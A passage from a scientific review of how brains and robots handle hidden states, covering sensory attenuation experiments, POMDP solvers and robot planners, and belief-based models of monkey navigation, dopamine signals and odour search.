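Other human experiments favour gating. *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena* (Kilteni and Ehrsson, 2022) points out that external touches also feel weaker and are harder to detect on a moving limb, although the person's movement did not cause them. In *Distinct role of central predictive mechanisms in tactile suppression* (Arikan, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024), participants tried to detect a touch on a limb shortly before they moved it or a device moved it. Passive movement is also known to reduce sensitivity, and a motor command cannot cause that reduction. But the reduction was stronger for active movement, so the command seems to add to it.

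The most direct challenge comes from hearing. About a tenth of a second after a sound, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative wave called the N1, which is usually smaller if the listener produced the sound. Many researchers have taken this reduction as a sign that the brain successfully predicted the sound. Tast, Schröger and Widmann (2025), in *Auditory N1 Suppression and Omission N1*, asked 36 people to press a button about every two seconds. In some blocks the button always played the same sound, such as a dog's bark, and in others it played a sound chosen at random from a large set, except that one press in five produced no sound. The participants later listened to a recording of the same sounds without pressing the button.

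The later part of the N1 was smaller when participants made the sounds themselves (2.12 microvolts against 2.71), but the reduction did not depend on whether they could predict which sound was coming. The earlier part showed no reduction. When a press was silent, the brain responded to the missing sound with a wave, which was larger when participants had known which sound to expect. Their brains had therefore predicted the sound, but the N1 suppression did not reflect the prediction. Tast and colleagues think unspecific gating may explain the suppression.

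This is good evidence against treating a smaller N1 as proof of a specific prediction, but weaker evidence about sounds people have produced all their lives. The participants made each repeated sound only 72 times in a block, whereas Schneider and colleagues' mice needed more than an hour and over a thousand tones to develop a specific filter. Speech gives a different result from button presses. Whitford and Ford report that the auditory cortex responds less to a person's own voice, but not when the experimenter distorts the voice as the person speaks. The signal must therefore contain some information about what the voice should sound like.

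Johnen and Zimmermann (2025), in *Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences*, question whether the command matters at all for sounds made by pressing a key. In experiments with 330 people, participants overestimated quiet tones and underestimated loud ones, as if drawing each judgement towards an average loudness. This bias was about twice as strong when participants produced the tone themselves as when it came at an unpredictable moment. But it was just as strong when they only watched two bars move towards each other, knowing the tone would sound when the bars met. A Bayesian observer would also shift uncertain judgements towards the average. On this account, a command helps because it lets the person predict when the tone will come, and a visual cue does so equally well.

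Measures of brain response and perceived intensity do not always agree either. Giannini, Nierhaus and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation*, had 28 people reach out to touch a virtual ball or wait for it to touch them. They could predict the moment of contact in both cases. Contact sometimes produced a click or a small electric pulse to the fingertip. Brain responses about 200 milliseconds later were smaller after active touch for both stimuli, but only the clicks seemed weaker to the participants. This result may differ from that of the force experiments because touching a ball does not normally feel like an electric pulse.

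### Inferring who caused a sensation

In *Modelling sensory attenuation as Bayesian causal inference across two datasets*, Eckert, Fuehrer and colleagues (2025) suggest that a forward model weakens a vibration produced by an experimenter because the nervous system sometimes mistakenly attributes it to the person's own movement.

They applied this idea to an earlier experiment in which 32 people stroked a grooved surface at about 203 millimetres per second. At that speed, grooves 5.08 millimetres apart make a finger vibrate 40 times a second, and grooves 0.85 millimetres apart about 240 times. Just before the finger reached the grooves, a device on it sometimes vibrated at one of these two rates. Participants were more likely to miss the vibration when its rate matched the one they could expect from moving their finger over the grooves.

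In the model, there is either no vibration, a vibration with an internal cause, or one with an external cause. An internal cause makes frequencies near the expected one most likely, while an external cause makes all frequencies equally likely. Suppose frequencies range from 0 to 100, and the person expects 40 with a standard deviation of 10 and considers both causes equally likely beforehand. A vibration at 40 has a probability density of 0.040 under the internal cause and 0.010 under the external one, so the chance that it is self-caused is 0.040 / 0.050 = 80%. At 70, the chance is about 4%. The person reports a vibration from the device only if an external cause is the most likely explanation.

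Eckert and colleagues also modelled an experiment in which 23 people watched a video of their moving hand, sometimes delayed by up to 417 milliseconds. Participants noticed delays less readily when they moved the hand themselves than when a device moved it. In the model, participants decide whether the movement they see and the movement they feel have a common cause.

The models fitted both experiments well. They also explain why attenuation can extend to outside events that resemble the agent's own effects, as tone A did for the running mice. However, Eckert and colleagues fitted the models to existing data and compared them with a version with uninformed parameters, not with a cancellation model of the same tasks. The fit therefore shows that causal inference could explain the results, but not that it explains them better than cancellation.

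### An experiment that could decide

Cancellation and conditioning can both weaken a sensation, so measuring how weak it feels will not distinguish them. A better experiment would vary how reliable an action's result is while keeping the average result the same, because conditioning requires the whole distribution of results and not just the average that cancellation requires.

The mouse treadmill could be adapted for this. Suppose a mouse's footstep tones have the same average loudness when it walks and when it runs, but the variance of their loudness is 1 squared decibel when it walks and 16 when it runs. After a week or more of training, the experimenter occasionally adds an outside change in loudness, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 16. If the mouse hears a tone 6 decibels louder than average, a Bayesian estimate of the outside change is 6 × 16 / (16 + v), where v is the variance of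 the footstep tones' loudness.

| How the mouse uses its command | Estimated outside change when walking | Estimated outside change when running |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | 0 dB | 0 dB |
| Cancellation | 6 dB | 6 dB |
| Conditioning | 5.6 dB | 3.0 dB |

Running reduces hearing in general, so the experiment would need another group of mice with the opposite arrangement, variable tones for walking and steady ones for running. If mice condition on their actions, they should be more sensitive to an outside change during whichever gait has the steady tones, and this difference should appear as soon as they change gait. If the difference took many tones to develop, ordinary adaptation to recent sounds could explain it.

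The experimenter would have to measure precision as well as perceived loudness. *The neural signatures of tactile attenuation and uncertainty during movement*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that changes in how strong a touch feels and in how finely people can judge it are associated with different patterns of brain activity. An experiment that measured only average perceived strength could therefore miss the effect of reliability.

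Tast and colleagues' comparison of repeated and random sounds comes closest to this design, since the result of a press is much less certain when it can produce any of dozens of sounds. That uncertainty was reflected in the response to a missing sound but not in the N1 suppression. But sounds such as a bark, a sneeze and a ship's horn have no meaningful average for the brain to subtract, so the comparison cannot show whether the listeners were cancelling or conditioning.

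## How well belief-based models fit robots and animals

An animal or robot that conditions on its actions needs a belief to update, and may be unable to compute the correct one. Engineers can program a robot to keep an approximate belief and test whether it does better than a robot without one. Researchers who study animals have to infer the belief from behaviour or neural activity, and a simpler mechanism can often produce the same data.

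### From exact solutions to sampling

As in the four-cell corridor, the number of plans that an exact POMDP solver may have to compare grows very quickly with their length. If Γₜ is the set of plans it needs when t steps remain, Lauri and colleagues give its worst-case size as

|Γₜ| = |A| · |Γₜ₋₁|^|Ω|

For the Tiger problem, this comes to more than 14 million plans for four steps. Usually too many plans remain even after the solver discards those that are never the best. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, recalls that most test problems once had fewer than 30 states and that the best algorithms still took many hours. The general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. A fast exact method for all POMDPs is therefore very unlikely.

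Point-based solvers approximate the best policy. They pick a finite set of beliefs that the agent could reach from its starting belief, and keep one plan for each. To improve the plan for a belief, the solver tries each action, computes the new belief after each possible observation, and finds the best stored plan for that new belief. It then keeps the action and follow-up plans with the highest value. With 1,000 beliefs, it never stores more than 1,000 plans, however far ahead it plans.

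The choice of beliefs matters a great deal. Kurniawati compares three solvers on an 870-state version of Tag, the problem of chasing a moving opponent.

| Solver | Which beliefs it adds | Time on Tag |
|---|---|---|
| PBVI | Those far from the beliefs it already has | About 50 hours |
| HSVI2 | Those where its upper and lower estimates of the value differ most | 2 hours, for a better policy |
| SARSOP | Those that a near-optimal policy would probably reach | 6 seconds, for a better policy still |

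Faster computers may account for part of the difference.

A robot can also plan online, working out only its next action from its current belief. The online solver POMCP represents the belief as a collection of particles, each a guess at the complete state. It repeatedly picks a particle, simulates a run of actions and observations from it, and averages the rewards. After a simulated history h, it tries the action a with the highest value of

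V(ha) + c · √(ln N(h) / N(ha))

where V(ha) is the average reward so far, N counts the simulations and c is a constant. Suppose c is 3, and POMCP has tried one action 90 times with an average of 5 and another 10 times with an average of 4. The scores are about 5.7 and 6.0, so it tries the less familiar action next. Once the robot has really acted, it moves every particle according to T, weights it by O(s′, a, o) and draws a new collection. The action enters both steps, as in the exact update.

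Planning far ahead remains difficult. With 10 actions and 100 possible observations, a full search tree has 10¹⁵ branches after five steps. The solver DESPOT considers only a fixed number of random scenarios, and with 500 of them its tree has at most 50 million branches. *Think Fast and Far* (Liang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing online planners still tend to do poorly beyond about 15 steps. The paper's own solver uses a very fast conventional motion planner to suggest long sequences of movements, and solves problems that need up to 3,000 steps. To avoid comparing every action, it adds a penalty for departing from the suggestions. This changes the problem, so the solver's answer may differ from the best policy for the original one.

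Some tasks need much less computation. Lauri and colleagues describe a shortcut called QMDP, which assumes that the agent will know the state exactly after its next action. In the Tiger problem, the expected future reward is then the same whatever the agent does now, so the agent only compares the −1 for listening with the expected immediate reward for opening a door. Opening a door is better once the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. The agent therefore keeps listening until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, as the best plan does. But if the agent can also do nothing for a reward of 0, QMDP makes it do nothing forever, because it always expects to know where the tiger is after the next step. Lauri and colleagues report that QMDP showed a similar weakness with a robot hand that located objects by touch, where a full POMDP solution outperformed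 it.

### Belief planners on physical robots

Hoerger, Song and colleagues (2019), in *POMDP-Based Candy Server*, describe a robot arm that picked up a cup, scooped candy with it and put it back on the table. Its camera misjudged the cup's position by about 3 cm on average, roughly the radius of the cup. The model for picking up the cup had these parts:

- **State:** the arm's six joint angles, whether the gripper was open, whether it held the cup, and the cup's position and orientation.
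- **Actions:** turning a joint by a fixed amount in either direction, opening or closing the gripper, and scanning the table.
- **Observations:** the joint angles, the gripper's setting, a grasp sensor that was right 90% of the time and, only after a scan, an estimate of where the cup was.

The observation function therefore depends on the action. With an online solver called Adaptive Belief Tree, the robot picked up a stationary cup in all 20 trials, while a conventional planner that moved the gripper to the cup's most likely position succeeded in 7. The robot using Adaptive Belief Tree often nudged the cup before closing its gripper, which reduced its uncertainty about where the cup was. Over seven days of public demonstrations, it completed 98% of about 150 runs of the whole task.

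The comparison does not show how much the belief itself helped, because the conventional planner computed a single path and might have done better if it could look again after a miss. The belief planner also needed two ready-made sequences of actions from its designers, one of which was to scan and then approach the cup. Without these, it failed in all five runs in which someone moved the cup. It never scanned, because the benefit of scanning lay too many steps ahead for the solver to find.

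Engineers had to estimate T and O for the candy robot, but Hoerger, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *VOiLA*, learned both from 50,000 simulated steps. Their four-legged robot searched a room for a jerry can hidden behind one of two boxes. The state consisted of 45 numbers, including the robot's posture and velocity and the positions of the boxes and the can. The robot had six movement commands and received 36 distances from a laser scanner. The learned observation model took the latest command as an input. The physical robot found the can in all 10 runs, but the researchers did not test any other planner on this task.

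In simulation, the same method (VOiLA) was compared with DreamerV3 and a recurrent version of Soft Actor-Critic, which both summarise the past in a neural network's memory, and with Visual Tree Search, another planner that uses beliefs. A robot had to cross a cluttered area without knowing which of five wall layouts it was in. All the methods collected their training data only in layouts 1 and 2.

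| Successful runs | VOiLA | DreamerV3 | Recurrent Soft Actor-Critic | Visual Tree Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 1 (training) | 94% | 86% | 94% | 14% |
| Layout 3 (new) | 98% | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Layout 4 (new) | 84% | 46% | 70% | 32% |
| Layout 5 (new) | 88% | 40% | 48% | 42% |

Layout 3 required a turn south, whereas both training layouts required a turn north. VOiLA could plan a new route, while the programs without an explicit belief relied on the one they had learned. However, VOiLA's state space included all five layouts, so it could plan for layouts that the other programs had not been trained on. Visual Tree Search, which used the same transition model as VOiLA, did fairly well in layout 3 but failed in most runs in layout 1. Keeping a belief is evidently not enough if the rest of the planner is weak. VOiLA also took a second to plan each step, while the learned programs chose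 an action in a hundredth of a second.

A more detailed belief does not always help either. *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026) compares versions of an object-retrieval planner. The full version succeeded in 19 of 25 trials. A version with a simpler belief succeeded in 20, and one that expected the same future observations whichever hypothesis was true succeeded in 21. These differences are too small to rank the versions. Removing the option to give up made a clear difference, because the planner then failed all five trials in which the object was absent.

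A robot may also fail for reasons its belief does not cover. In *POMDP-based Object Search with Growing State Space and Hybrid Action Domain* (2026), a robot looking for a red bottle succeeded in 6 of 20 real trials. In every failed trial, a basic action went wrong because of a hardware, communication or perception problem. A POMDP can represent actions that fail, but someone has to include those failures in the transition function T.

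### Robots without an explicit belief

The vision-language-action models that control many current robots keep no explicit belief, and work from the latest images and joint positions, sometimes with a short history. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) tested one of them, π0.5, on a real robot. It succeeded in 95% of trials when it had to put a named object in a given place, but in none when it had to work out which object was meant, such as the smallest one or the one a child sleeps with. The two other systems tested succeeded in at least 90% of those trials. The robot could see all the objects, so its failures came from interpreting the instruction and are little evidence that it needed a belief.

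A better test would hide something the robot had seen earlier. Suppose the robot opens one of two identical drawers, finds it empty and closes it. The next image looks the same as the first, so a policy that uses only the latest image may keep opening the same drawer.

A policy with memory can develop something like a belief without being designed to. In 2022, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst trained recurrent neural networks on simulated tasks with hidden states and compared the networks' internal activity with the correct Bayesian belief. As the networks learned to predict reward, their activity carried more information about the belief over variables that mattered for the task, and less about the belief over irrelevant ones. The networks were much smaller than those that now control robots, but the result shows that a controller can track hidden states even if its designer never wrote down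 T or O.

### The model an animal acts on

An animal that performs poorly may use its beliefs well but have a wrong model of the world. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for finding the POMDP that an animal acts as if it were solving.

Belief-based models have been applied to a virtual reality task called "catching fireflies". A target flashes briefly on the ground, and the animal has to steer to its location and stop there. The ground has no lasting landmarks, only a texture that produces optic flow, the streaming of the image as the animal moves. The animal can estimate its speed from this flow, but it must add up its movements to know how far it still has to go.

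Let φ stand for the true rules of the task and θ for the rules the animal assumes, including its assumptions about rewards and sensor noise. The assumed belief update is

b(sₜ) ∝ O(oₜ | sₜ; θ) · ∫ T(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁; θ) · b(sₜ₋₁) dsₜ₋₁

An experimenter can record the states s and actions a, but not the animal's observations o or beliefs b. The method deals with this as follows:

1. A neural network learns a good policy for every θ in a wide range, with θ as one of its inputs.
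2. Starting from a guess at θ, the program generates many sequences of observations that the animal could have had, and computes the beliefs that would follow.
3. It adjusts θ to increase the average over these sequences of Σₜ [ln O(oₜ | sₜ; θ) + ln π(aₜ | bₜ; θ)].
4. It repeats the last two steps until θ settles.

The O term favours values of θ that make the imagined observations likely, and the π term favours values that make the recorded actions likely. With 500 trials from a simulated agent, the recovered values closely matched the true ones. Kwon and colleagues used a simulated agent because the true values are known only in simulation, so their paper does not show that real animals fit the model.

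The same behaviour could have several explanations. An animal that always stops 10% short of the target may overestimate its speed by 11%, or it may find steering tiring and accept a lower chance of reward. The method uses whole paths to many targets to distinguish between such explanations, but it can choose only among the models the researchers provide.

The observation function O(o | s; θ) does not take the action as an input, although optic flow depends on how fast the animal chooses to move. Leaving the action out is correct if the state includes the animal's current velocity, as Ay's group would recommend. But eye movements also shift the image on the retina, and the model has no action for them, only for moving forward and turning.

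Monkeys can do the task fairly well. In one session that *Coding of latent variables in sensory, parietal, and frontal cortices* presents as typical, the distance a monkey travelled rose by about 0.9 metres for each extra metre to the target. *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex* reports that researchers could decode hidden task variables from neural activity in three monkeys, and that the decoded values predicted the monkeys' errors on individual trials. When the researchers changed the rules of the virtual world, the neurons' responses to hidden variables changed greatly, while their responses to sensory and motor variables hardly changed.

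This is good evidence that the monkeys keep a running estimate of something they cannot see. It is weaker evidence for a belief in the full sense, because a monkey that tracked only a single number for the remaining distance, without its uncertainty, might produce similar results. A test to distinguish the two should change how reliable the senses are. *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity* describes a version of the task with 50 times fewer elements in the optic flow, in which monkeys have to rely more on what they have learned about the joystick. Suppose the speed that a monkey predicts from its joystick has a variance of 1 and the speed it sees has a variance of 0.25. A Kalman filter would give the optic flow a weight of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the variance of the optic flow rose fiftyfold, to 12.5, the weight would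 fall to 0.07. An animal that adjusted its weights this way would be using its uncertainty as well as its best guess.

### Dopamine and hidden states

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond when a reward is better than expected. In the standard account, their activity resembles the prediction error

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

where V is the expected future reward. In 2006, Daw, Courville and Touretzky proposed that when an animal cannot observe the state, its brain computes V from a belief over possible states.

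Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time*, tested this in mice. An odour announced a reward that arrived after a varying delay. In one task the reward always came, and in the other it never came in a tenth of trials. As the wait goes on, a mouse should expect the reward more strongly in the first task, but increasingly suspect in the second that no reward is coming.

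Suppose the reward comes after one, two or three seconds with equal probability, is worth 1, and loses 5% of its value for each second of waiting. These are the prediction errors when it arrives:

| Time of reward | Reward always comes | Reward comes in 90% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 2 seconds | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 3 seconds | 0 | 0.25 |

The dopamine responses followed this pattern, shrinking with longer delays when the reward was certain and growing with longer delays when it was not. Starkweather and colleagues concluded that the dopamine system combines stored values with inference about hidden states.

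But a timer could produce the same numbers without the brain computing a probability. Suppose a mouse's brain learned a separate value for each moment after the odour, and reset the timer when the reward arrived. In this task, the time since the odour determines the correct belief, so ordinary learning would eventually give each moment the same value as the belief-based model does.

*Belief state representation in the dopamine system* describes a task that a simple timer cannot solve. Eleven mice received small rewards in some blocks of five trials and large rewards in others, with the same odour in both. After the mice had learned this, the researchers occasionally gave them blocks of intermediate rewards. A mouse that infers which kind of block it is in should treat a fairly small reward as a sign of a small block, and then find the next reward of the same size better than expected.

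For example, suppose the usual rewards are 1 and 10, and the mouse judges their size with a standard deviation of 3. After a first reward of 4, the probability of a large block is 18%, so the mouse expects 0.18 × 10 + 0.82 × 1 ≈ 2.6 on the next trial. The table compares this mouse with one that starts from the average of 5.5 and moves its expectation halfway to each reward.

| Size of both rewards | Second error with inference | Second error with simple averaging |
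|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −2.3 |
| 2 | +0.7 | −1.8 |
| 4 | +1.4 | −0.8 |
| 6 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| 8 | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| 10 | +0.1 | +2.3 |

The error rises steadily with the size of the reward under simple averaging, but rises, falls and rises again under inference. The dopamine responses did not rise steadily, which rules out simple averaging. But they can be explained without assuming that the mouse represents probabilities, since a mouse that classified each reward as "small" or "large" and recalled the usual amount for that class would also produce an error that rises, falls and rises again.

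These models leave the mice's actions out of the observation function without harm, because the mice did not have to do anything to bring about the odour or the reward. But the action matters in a task where mice choose between two options. Suppose the better option gives a reward 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and the mouse does not know which is which. If it chooses the left and gets nothing, the chance that the left is better falls from 50% to 20%. If it does not know which side it chose, it cannot learn from the lack of a reward which side is better.

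The mouse can also infer that the right-hand option now has a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 probability of reward. A standard value learner updates its estimate only for the option it chose, so it would leave the right at 0.5. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* reports that dopamine release reflected this kind of inference strongly and consistently. A value learner that raises its estimate of one option whenever it lowers the other could produce the same result, and the paper also considers such models.

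Dopamine may respond to a belief without helping to form it. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* reports that rewards strongly affected mice's later choices, but activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons at the time of the outcome did not. On this account, a reward changes the next choice because it is evidence about the state of the world. Dopamine activity also varied with the animals' movements, so a model without actions leaves out part of what drives the neurons.

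### Searching for the source of a smell

Wind breaks an odour into scattered patches, so an animal far from the source cannot simply move to where the smell is stronger. In 2007, Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman proposed a search method called infotaxis. The searcher keeps a belief about where the source could be and makes the move it expects will reduce its uncertainty the most.

Smelling nothing is also evidence about where the source is. Suppose the searcher expects 0.5 detections per step if the source is near and 0.1 if it is far, and initially considers both equally likely. Detections arrive at random, so a step with none has probability e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61 if the source is near and e^−0.1 ≈ 0.90 if it is far. After five such steps, the probability that the source is near has fallen from 50% to 12%.

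Simulated searchers that used infotaxis made zigzags and wide sweeps like those of moths. But a moth could also produce such paths simply by flying upwind when it meets the odour and sweeping from side to side when it loses it. Verano, Panizon and Celani found in 2023 that controllers with only a few memory states, optimised for the task, could also search in a lifelike way. The shape of a path is therefore weak evidence that an animal keeps a map of probabilities.

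The observation function in infotaxis depends on the searcher's position, not on its last action. This leaves out a choice many mammals make, whether to sniff along the ground or stop and raise their heads. In 2022, Rigolli, Reddy, Seminara and Vergassola included this choice in a POMDP of an animal following an odour plume. Their simulated animal could sniff near the ground while moving or stop to sniff the air, so what it observed depended on its action. Under the best policies they found, the animal alternated between the two and stopped more often far from the source, where odour was easier to detect in the air than near the ground. Rodents also pause to sniff the air when there is a breeze. A model whose observations depended only on position could not explain these pauses, because the simulated animal would gain nothing by raising its head.
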